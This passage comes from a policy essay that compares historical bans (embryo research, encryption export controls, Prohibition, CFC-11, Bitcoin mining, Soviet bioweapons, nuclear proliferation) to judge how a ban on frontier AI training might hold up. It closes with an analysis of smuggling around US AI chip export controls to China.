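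A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* exposed the project in November 2018, after finding its entry in a public register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had been preparing to announce the births himself, with a scientific paper and videos. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had told the public. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

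A displaced share would mean little here, because almost nobody was doing the work before the rules existed. A ban can still fail in such a field if one person breaks it, as He Jiankui did. But by the end of 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of an edited child, though the technique is widely known. As with reproductive cloning, few scientists wanted to be associated with such work.

Investors have been less reluctant to support embryo editing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was considering working in the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, was reportedly interested in Honduras. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to review trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. No such trial can lawfully begin without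 the agency's review, so the restriction works as a ban. The companies have responded by looking for another country to work in, and they have talked to the press about it. Preventive says it will not try to create a child unless its research shows that the method is safe.

### Encryption

American controls on encryption in the 1990s restricted exports but not research or domestic use. Companies could generally sell encryption products abroad only if the secret key was no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion (2^40) possible keys. In 1995 a French student broke one message from the Netscape browser in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations. The American version of Netscape used 128-bit keys, so the same search would have taken 2^88 times as long.

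US export controls on encryption did not stop the software from spreading abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years, then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The government abandoned most of the controls in 2000.

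The policy did change ordinary products while it lasted. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, so for several years they probably had weaker protection than Americans. Some websites still accepted the old export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them. The Mechanize founders are right that the policy collapsed, but it shaped what companies sold for longer than they suggest.

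### Which of these AI research resembles

The table compares the cases on features that affect how easily researchers can carry on.

| Field and restriction | Equipment | Main source of money | Need to publish | Ease of copying | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, US funding limit | Specialised laboratory and living cells | Federal government, later also states and donors | High | Low for cells, high for methods | Large fall, then recovery by 2007 |
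| Stem cells, legal limits in ten countries | Same | Mostly governments | High | Same | About 60% below the level expected from other stem cell research |
| Psychedelics, licences and scheduling | Small amounts of the drug, a clinic and patients | Government at first, later charities | High, to win approval as a medicine | Moderate, since chemists can follow a recipe | Nearly none for decades |
| Recombinant DNA, voluntary pause | Ordinary biology laboratory | Mostly governments | High | High for trained biologists | Selected experiments stopped for seven months |
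| Pathogens, 2014–2017 funding pause | High-containment laboratory | Mostly governments | High | High for genetic sequences, lower for live viruses | About 20 projects stopped, roughly half resumed early |
| Edited embryos, bans and guidelines | Fertility clinic | Private | High for a scientist seeking fame, low for a clinic | High for methods | One known secret project; companies looking abroad |
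| Encryption, export controls | A computer | Very little needed | Low | Free and exact | Continued openly in many countries |

Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a limit on federal research grants would hardly affect it. The stem cell policy of 2001 is therefore a poor guide to what a ban would do, and the laws in countries such as Germany are a better one. Harvard could replace lost federal money with tens of millions of dollars from donors, but a frontier developer that lost its investors and customers would need billions, which few donors could provide, especially in secret.

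AI companies have less need to publish than biologists do. He Jiankui wanted credit for his work, so he was always going to reveal it. A company that uses a hidden model to trade on financial markets has no such reason to reveal the model. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and their researchers are used to working without publishing. Evidence from academic science, where unpublished work does little for a career, may therefore make a ban on AI research look easier to enforce than it would be.

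A frontier training run, however, needs a large data centre, which makes it harder to hide than any of the research in the table, including work on dangerous pathogens. He Jiankui needed a few embryos and the help of a fertility clinic, and Zimmermann needed a personal computer.

Copying a finished model is as easy as copying PGP, so a ban would come too late for models already released for download, although it could still stop the training of more powerful successors. Research on methods also resembles encryption research more than stem cell research, at least when a scientist can test an idea on a few chips. A law against large training runs would do little to stop such small experiments, though how far they could advance the most capable AI without large ones is a separate technical question.

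Researchers can also move to a related topic that is still legal. Furman and colleagues decided against using other stem cells as their main comparison because laboratories could easily switch to them from embryonic ones. AI researchers limited by a compute threshold could similarly switch to smaller models. That might lead them towards safer systems, as restrictions on embryo research may have encouraged Yamanaka's work. It might also speed up the algorithmic progress that makes any fixed threshold less effective.

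## How much activity survived past bans on goods and weapons

Estimates of how much activity survived bans on goods and weapons come from death records, air samples, internet addresses and defectors, because bootleggers and secret weapons laboratories didn't publish their work. Research done within the rules on stem cells or psychedelics can be measured by counting published papers.

### Alcohol in the United States

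From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling, transporting or importing alcoholic drinks. Drinking remained legal under federal law. Families could ferment fruit juice at home, and doctors could prescribe whiskey. Official consumption figures stopped because they came from taxes on legal sales.

Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, therefore inferred consumption from deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They estimated how each of these moved with drinking in years that had official figures, then applied those estimates to Prohibition. Consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, but within several years it was back to 60–70%. The displaced share was therefore about 0.3 at the start and 0.6–0.7 later, or somewhat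 less if we exclude legal wine and prescribed alcohol.

Deaths from cirrhosis fall soon after people drink less, because the liver begins to recover soon after someone stops. But the liver usually fails only after years of heavy drinking, so deaths rise long after drinking does, and drinking may have recovered before the death rate did. Arrests depend on how strictly the police enforce the law as well as on how much people drink.

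Miron later concluded, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999), that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans made little difference to cirrhosis deaths, while national Prohibition reduced them by about 10–20%. If deaths are proportional to drinking, that implies a displaced share of 0.8–0.9. Estimates by Miron and his coauthors therefore range from 0.3 to about 1, even though Prohibition is one of the most closely studied bans.

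How much Prohibition raised alcohol prices is also disputed. Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition, collected retail prices to show that it was working. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses his figures to argue the opposite. They show that beer rose in price by more than 700% and spirits by 270%. Spirits rose less because a bootlegger can hide a case of whiskey more easily than the same amount of alcohol in beer. Drinkers switched to spirits, and by Cato's account they drank more of them than before the ban. Miron thinks alcohol prices as a whole may not have risen much, since bootleggers paid no taxes and could evade the law cheaply.

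If Fisher's prices are right, the illegal-market model gives a plausible result. With an elasticity of −0.5, a price eight times as high would cut beer purchases to about 35% of their earlier level. But the model leaves out the switch from beer to spirits, which may be the more useful precedent for AI. When a ban makes bulky goods riskier to handle, people have a reason to switch to more concentrated ones. Hidden AI developers would likewise have a reason to get more ability out of each chip.

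The authorities knew about the illegal trade from the start, since any customer could find it. But the federal government began with about 1,500 enforcement agents, or one for every 70,000 Americans.

### British textile machines

For almost 150 years, Britain tried to keep its machines in the country. Parliament banned the export of stocking frames in 1696 and of cotton machinery in 1774, and until 1824 it also forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad. From 1825 the government licensed the export of some machines, and in 1843 it lifted the ban.

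The Mechanize founders cite the smuggling of British designs as evidence that such controls fail. Smugglers shipped machines in mislabelled crates, much as others now move AI chips past American export controls, but the most damaging losses came from emigrants who knew how to build the machines. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York in 1789 without drawings or models. By the end of 1790 he had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island, with machines like those Richard Arkwright had patented in England in 1769. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's company became one of the largest machine makers in Europe.

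A displaced share is hard to define here, because the cotton machines were so new that Britain had exported hardly any before the ban. Nobody counted the smuggled ones either. The resulting mills operated openly, but in other countries, where British customs officers had no authority. By the 1840s British machine makers were complaining that the law mainly protected their foreign competitors.

The ban may still have slowed the spread of the technology. Two decades passed between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill, but Americans also had little capital and few mechanics, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the law.

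### CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production worldwide by 2010, and from 2006 they reported making almost none.

Scientists discovered from atmospheric measurements that somebody was still making CFC-11 despite the ban. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the concentration measured at remote stations around the world fell steadily by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also widened by half, which pointed to a new source in the north, because air mixes slowly across the equator. At the Mauna Loa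 observatory in Hawaii, autumn air from eastern Asia began to carry extra CFC-11 along with other industrial chemicals, which it had not done before 2013.

Montzka and his coauthors calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for up to half of that, but their simulations could not reproduce the measurements without some increase in emissions. Leaks from old foam and demolished buildings were too small and too gradual to explain it. The most likely source was unreported new production.

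*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the gas to eastern China. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40–60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Scientists could not locate the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station nearby. Eighteen Chinese foam makers had also told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11.

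Production was larger than emissions, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years. UNEP's *CFC-11* estimates that undisclosed production began around 2007 and reached 40,000–70,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. World production had peaked at about 400,000 tonnes in the late 1980s, so the displaced share was

40,000/400,000 to 70,000/400,000 = 0.10 to 0.18

How good a result that is for the ban depends on the baseline. Rich countries, which had made most of the world's CFC-11, had stopped production by 1996. Developing countries reported making less than 50,000 tonnes a year even at their peak. If all the undisclosed production took place there, it was about as large as their highest legal output.

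Detection took about 11 years from the start of secret production and more than five from the jump in emissions. Old foam was already leaking tens of thousands of tonnes a year, which helped to hide the new gas. An earlier clue was that the concentration did not fall faster after 2002, as it should have while the old foam ran out of gas, but nobody concluded that factories were cheating.

The violation ended quickly once the scientists published their results. China began inspections in 2018, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Inspectors found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied. Most producers seem to have stopped without being caught, and some had probably begun to cut back before the discovery became public. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the episode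 the treaty's first known substantive violation. UNEP expects the violation to delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

### Bitcoin mining in China

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest thing so far to a ban on computing. Miners fill warehouses with machines that guess numbers until one machine finds a number that fits a pattern, and the Bitcoin network pays the winner in new coins. Like AI training, mining takes custom chips and a lot of electricity. Analysts measure it by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

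China had 75.5% of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Bitcoin Mining Dominance Was Slipping Before the Crackdown Started*. The government then banned mining. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reported that the world's hashrate dropped by 38% in June 2021 and that declared mining in China had effectively fallen to zero. But the next set of figures put China's share at 22.3% in September 2021, and CoinDesk titled a 2022 article *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining*.

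The reported figure of zero for Chinese mining was probably wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that no one could have built that many hidden sites in a month. Many Chinese miners probably never stopped, but sent their traffic through foreign servers for two months to hide their location, then grew confident enough to return to Chinese servers, which are faster and so slightly more profitable.

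The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards. The pools record each miner's internet address and give the centre totals by country. The centre's *Methodology* gives the pools' combined share of world mining as 32–38%, and most of them once had their headquarters in China. Miners can disguise their internet addresses, and Germany and Ireland regularly appear in the data with a few per cent of the world's mining, though the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

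These figures still allow a rough estimate that 40–60% of China's mining continued after the ban. The whole network was running at about 150 exahashes per second at the start of 2021, so China's 46% share in April was about 70. China's total was 30 in September and about 40 the following January. The miners kept going by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

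Much of the rest moved abroad. The American share of the world's hashrate rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. The ban did not cause all of the American increase, because mining there was already growing fast. By December the world's hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban, so the displaced share worldwide was probably close to 1 within six months.

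Bitcoin's design makes it unusually easy for mining to move elsewhere. The network pays out about the same number of coins each day however many people are mining, so when Chinese miners switched off their machines, the remaining miners earned more. A machine works just as well in Texas as in Sichuan, and miners don't need customers.

Bitcoin mining in China has continued since the 2021 ban. By October 2025 China had 14% of the world total, as miners took advantage of cheap power and a surplus of data centres, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025). Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts the share at 12.2% in mid-2026. Enforcement in Xinjiang had helped to reduce Chinese mining by 8% over the previous year. Both estimates come from Luxor, a mining company that combines pool data with information on machine sales and software,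 so they aren't strictly comparable with the Cambridge figures.

China's share of world Bitcoin mining has therefore fallen by almost three quarters since April 2021. But its current 12.2% share amounts to about 115 exahashes per second, well above the roughly 70 it had when mining was legal. New machines make far more guesses for the same electricity. If a banned technology keeps improving elsewhere and people can smuggle in the improvements, the underground industry can grow more powerful even as its share of the world total shrinks. For a technology whose danger depends on absolute capability, that growth in power matters more than the falling share.

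An important difference from AI is that mining machines are much easier to scatter than the chips in a frontier training run. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, so a thousand of them earn as much in separate barns as in one building, whereas the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and helped to administer it, but expanded its own programme.

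Around 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other civilian products. By the late 1980s it employed around 30,000 people at dozens of sites, and the whole weapons programme, including military laboratories, may have employed 60,000. A factory at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, was designed to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. The programme had been much smaller in 1972, so the displaced share was greater than 1 by any reasonable measure.

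The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect anything. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American satellites photographed suspicious buildings in the 1970s, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines or bacterial pesticides.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but some outside scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson proved that the spores came from the plant by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of it on the same day.

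By then defectors had revealed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the scale of the work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed it. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and ordered it shut down. The leak came seven years after the treaty, and Pasechnik's account 17 years after it. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories, so nobody outside can be sure all the work stopped.

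It is remarkable that so many people kept the secret for so long. Suppose that each of 30,000 workers independently has a small chance r of exposing a project each year. For the project to have an even chance of lasting 16 years, r must satisfy

(1 − r)^(30,000 × 16) = 0.5

which makes r about 1 in 700,000. Few employers could expect such discretion. But most of these workers knew only their own part of the job, the secret police watched them, and ordinary Soviet citizens could not leave the country. A company in a democracy would have none of these protections.

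American restraint didn't persuade the Soviet side either. Alibek said he believed the United States was hiding its own programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. A country that wants its rivals to hold back may therefore gain from letting them inspect it, even when it has nothing to hide.

### Secret nuclear programmes

Governments have done much better at finding nuclear weapons programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites and have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have such weapons (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

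If the 31 to 38 programmes in Maas's survey include these ten successes, 21 to 28 programmes ended without a bomb. Some were little more than studies. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil went further before giving up. Discovery was only one reason they stopped. The United States also offered some countries protection and threatened to withdraw it from others, and in Argentina and Brazil civilian governments replaced military ones.

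Five treaty members went especially far in secret after 1980. The dates are approximate, and foreign intelligence agencies sometimes knew before the public did.

| Country | Secret work began | Exposed | Main clue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1981 | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | An exile group named the sites | No known weapon; Israel and the United States bombed the sites in 2025 |
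| North Korea | 1989 | 1992 | Plutonium samples that did not match its declaration | Left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | 1995 | 2003 | Centrifuge parts on a ship that Western governments intercepted | Gave up the programme |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence, including photographs of a reactor | Israel bombed the reactor |

The median time to exposure was eight years. As far as anyone knows, none of the five had a weapon when its work was exposed, and only North Korea has built one since. Countries outside the treaty were no better or worse at keeping secrets than its members. American officials learned of Israel's reactor in 1960, several years before Israel had a bomb, and a Soviet satellite found South Africa's test site in 1977.

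Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear weapons programmes are hard to hide because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either one requires large facilities or releases material that inspectors can detect. Inspectors concentrate on the uranium and plutonium because the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory.

This record includes some luck. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly during the 1980s but missed most of its nuclear work because they looked only at the sites Iraq had declared. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, it might have had a bomb within a few years. After that failure, many countries agreed to let inspectors visit undeclared sites too. In 2003 the United States and its allies made the opposite mistake, invading Iraq partly to stop a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

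A government can also avoid hiding anything until late in the process. Allison and Herzog describe "hedging", in which a country builds up its abilities under a legal civilian programme and puts off deciding whether to make a weapon. Compute thresholds would allow the same strategy in AI, since a country could lawfully build data centres and train specialists, then break the limit within months. Allison and Herzog also worry that AI will make nuclear cheating easier by replacing some of the experts a secret programme needs, while inspection agencies tend to improve only after a crisis. In their illustrative model, detection starts at 50 points and concealment at 20. They acknowledge that these numbers are arbitrary, but the numbers are consistent with the usual view that inspectors are still ahead.

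### Why some bans held better than others

| Case | Displaced share | Time to detection | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alcohol | About 0.3 at first, then 0.6–0.7; later studies suggest 0.8 or more | None needed | Customers, arrests and illness |
| British machinery | Unknown | None needed for mills abroad | Seized crates and foreign mills |
| CFC-11 | 0.10–0.18 of peak world production, but perhaps about 1 in developing countries | About 11 years | Air measurements |
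| Bitcoin mining in China | 0.4–0.6 within China, near 1 worldwide | About three months, though the figures came out after 11 | Internet addresses |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 1 | Seven years to the first strong clue, 17 to a full account | A leak and defectors |
| Nuclear weapons, five treaty members | Not measurable; one of the five built a bomb | 3–17 years | Samples, intelligence, a seized cargo and informants |

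Quick detection did not make a ban effective. Everyone knew about the bootleggers, and Chinese officials knew that Bitcoin mining continued, but both had too many small operators to shut down. Scientists took 11 years to notice the secret CFC-11 production, which then largely stopped within about a year. A ban on frontier training would involve far fewer sites than either alcohol or Bitcoin mining, so enforcement would depend more on finding sites and less on the work of closing them.

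Demand explains part of the difference. Millions of people wanted alcohol and would pay several times the old price for it. Foam makers used CFC-11 only because it was cheap and the substitutes were sometimes scarce or awkward, so a moderate risk of punishment was enough to persuade them to switch. There is always demand for Bitcoin mining because the network pays miners automatically.

Physical traces helped detect violations only when they were unambiguous. New CFC-11 in the air had no innocent explanation, and undeclared plutonium has few. But a fermentation tank could have been making vaccine rather than biological weapons. A large data centre is similarly ambiguous, because its size does not reveal what the chips inside are doing.

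Whether a treaty included inspection rights mattered less than what those rights allowed. The Biological Weapons Convention had none and failed badly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had them in the 1980s, but Iraq cheated at sites the inspectors had no right to visit. Scientists could sample the air over Hawaii without anyone's permission, which is probably the main reason the CFC-11 violation was discovered.

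Government support made the greatest difference to how much activity survived. Chinese foam makers had no protection once Beijing came under international pressure, and their production collapsed. The Soviet programme had a superpower to pay its staff, guard its buildings and lie to foreign governments. Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but Philpot estimates that mining grew by a fifth in a single quarter, because most of the miners work for the state.

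The Soviet programme is the strongest historical support for the claim that a ban drives work underground. After the ban, the work grew and became more secret, and a careless accident killed dozens of people. But nobody in the programme was competing for customers or profit. Soviet leaders wanted the weapons for military reasons and could pay for them without selling any. The case therefore gives little reason to expect AI companies to continue in secret after a ban, but good reason to expect that a government might, if it thought superintelligence would decide a war and knew that no one could inspect its laboratories.

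## What chip smuggling shows about a partial ban

American controls on AI chip exports to China are closer to a ban on AI than any of these precedents. They restrict the same equipment that a ban on frontier training would have to, and smugglers have had four years to find ways around them.

### The rules since October 2022

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell chips above certain performance limits to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls a year later. Since then, companies have also needed a licence to sell these chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*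 (2026).

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well. The administration lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

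The United States loosened the rules further in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the much faster H200 to case-by-case review. The conditions include a cap on exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers and a fee of 25% of the price, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026). Few H200s reached Chinese buyers. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 that Washington allowed them, because Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

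Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres, a loophole described by McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit in the government's units; it equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

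### How many chips got through

Smuggling has grown well past the early forecasts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected smugglers to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, and called tens or hundreds the ideal maximum (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips had reached China in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. The estimate came from a simulation that repeatedly drew values from plausible ranges for the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale, though the researchers thought these figures were probably unreliable.

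Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legal supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose that half of these really reached China, and that a quarter of all smuggling has come to light. The total would then be

282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 564,000

Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives a median of 530,000. The 25% detection rate is an educated guess, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At a rate of 10%, the simpler calculation would give 1.4 million, and at 80% it would give 176,000.

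The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, and gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same chips and news reports appear in both methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table shows all the estimates converted to H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

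| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

Both sets of figures show smuggling roughly tripling in a year. Stricter rules were part of the reason. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers lost their best legal option, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips by July.

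Most of the smuggling that American prosecutors have described comes from one case. These are the quantities that Epoch AI attributes to four of the main ones:

| US case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000, many of them newer than the H100 | 141,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, an older chip | 126 |

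Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth reached China, so the figure of 141,000 may be too high. Another large case has not led to American charges. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are.

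Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations. If undetected smuggling is equally concentrated, officials could stop most of it by watching a few very large buyers. But investigators are more likely to notice large operations, so small dealers may account for a larger share of the trade than of the list.

### A third of China's supply and 3% of the world's

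By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They had three times the computing power of all the H20s China had bought legally before the April 2025 restriction, but made up only about 3% of an implied world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents.

The displaced share depends on how many chips China would have had without the controls, and nobody knows that. Before the United States tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia earned roughly 20–25% of its data-centre revenue in China and the other countries those rules affected. If China would otherwise have had a fifth of the world's AI computing power, or 4.4 million H100-equivalents, the smuggled part is

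0.66 million / 4.4 million = 0.15

Depending on the smuggling estimate used, this share is between 0.07 and 0.36. Including computing power rented in other countries would raise it, but Epoch AI did not count that.

Chinese companies also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic factories, which brought their total to nearly 1.9 million, or 42% of the hypothetical 4.4 million without controls. On these assumptions, the controls cut China's computing power by more than half, even though smugglers supplied a third of what was left. But if China would have had only a tenth of the world's computing power without controls, smuggled chips equal 30% of that hypothetical total, up from 15%, and China ended up with about 85% of it.

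### China's distance from the frontier

China's largest data centres are far smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

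Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than this suggests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The true gap may be larger, because leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

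A follower probably needs less computing power than a leader, because it can read published research, copy designs that others have shown to work and train its model on a better model's answers. Chinese developers may therefore have stayed close behind partly because American companies kept moving ahead. If a ban stopped the leaders, a hidden project would have to make its own discoveries, and a shortage of chips would probably slow the project more than it has slowed Moonshot.

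Computing power also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, and benchmark scores measure neither. But Horinger is large enough for dangerous work. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would begin, in about four days.

### Chinese chips in place of American ones

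Critics say the controls encourage China to build its own chips. Brookings argues that shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market lets Chinese suppliers replace them, and cites GLM-5, a capable model that the Chinese company Zhipu built using only Chinese chips. Brookings also argued that AI progress had stalled. Events since February have disproved that claim, but this error does not affect its point about substitutes.

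The evidence of substitution has grown quickly. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built on their own by 2025, and whose training hardware was public, had used Chinese chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by August 2026. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Handling live traffic means running a finished model, which is easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that developers are beginning to use Chinese chips for training too.

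The controls probably sped this up by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who had nowhere else to buy, much as high energy prices encouraged energy inventions. But China wanted its own chips long before 2022, and Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training in 2019. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that it would now protect its chipmakers whatever Washington did. Four years of American restrictions may have helped persuade it to do so, which makes the effect of the controls hard to separate from that of China's own ambitions.

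Supporters of the controls answer that China's substitutes are too few and too slow to close the gap. The United States and its allies also restrict chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would produce about 99 times as much computing power in total. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times its own domestic supply, it would produce only a ninth as much computing power. The corresponding figures for 2026 are 73 times as much memory and nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte, which gives Nvidia a lead of about 200 times.

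Chinese chips also come with worse software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That is good reason to think the controls still have a large effect, though that effect depends heavily on governments keeping them in place.

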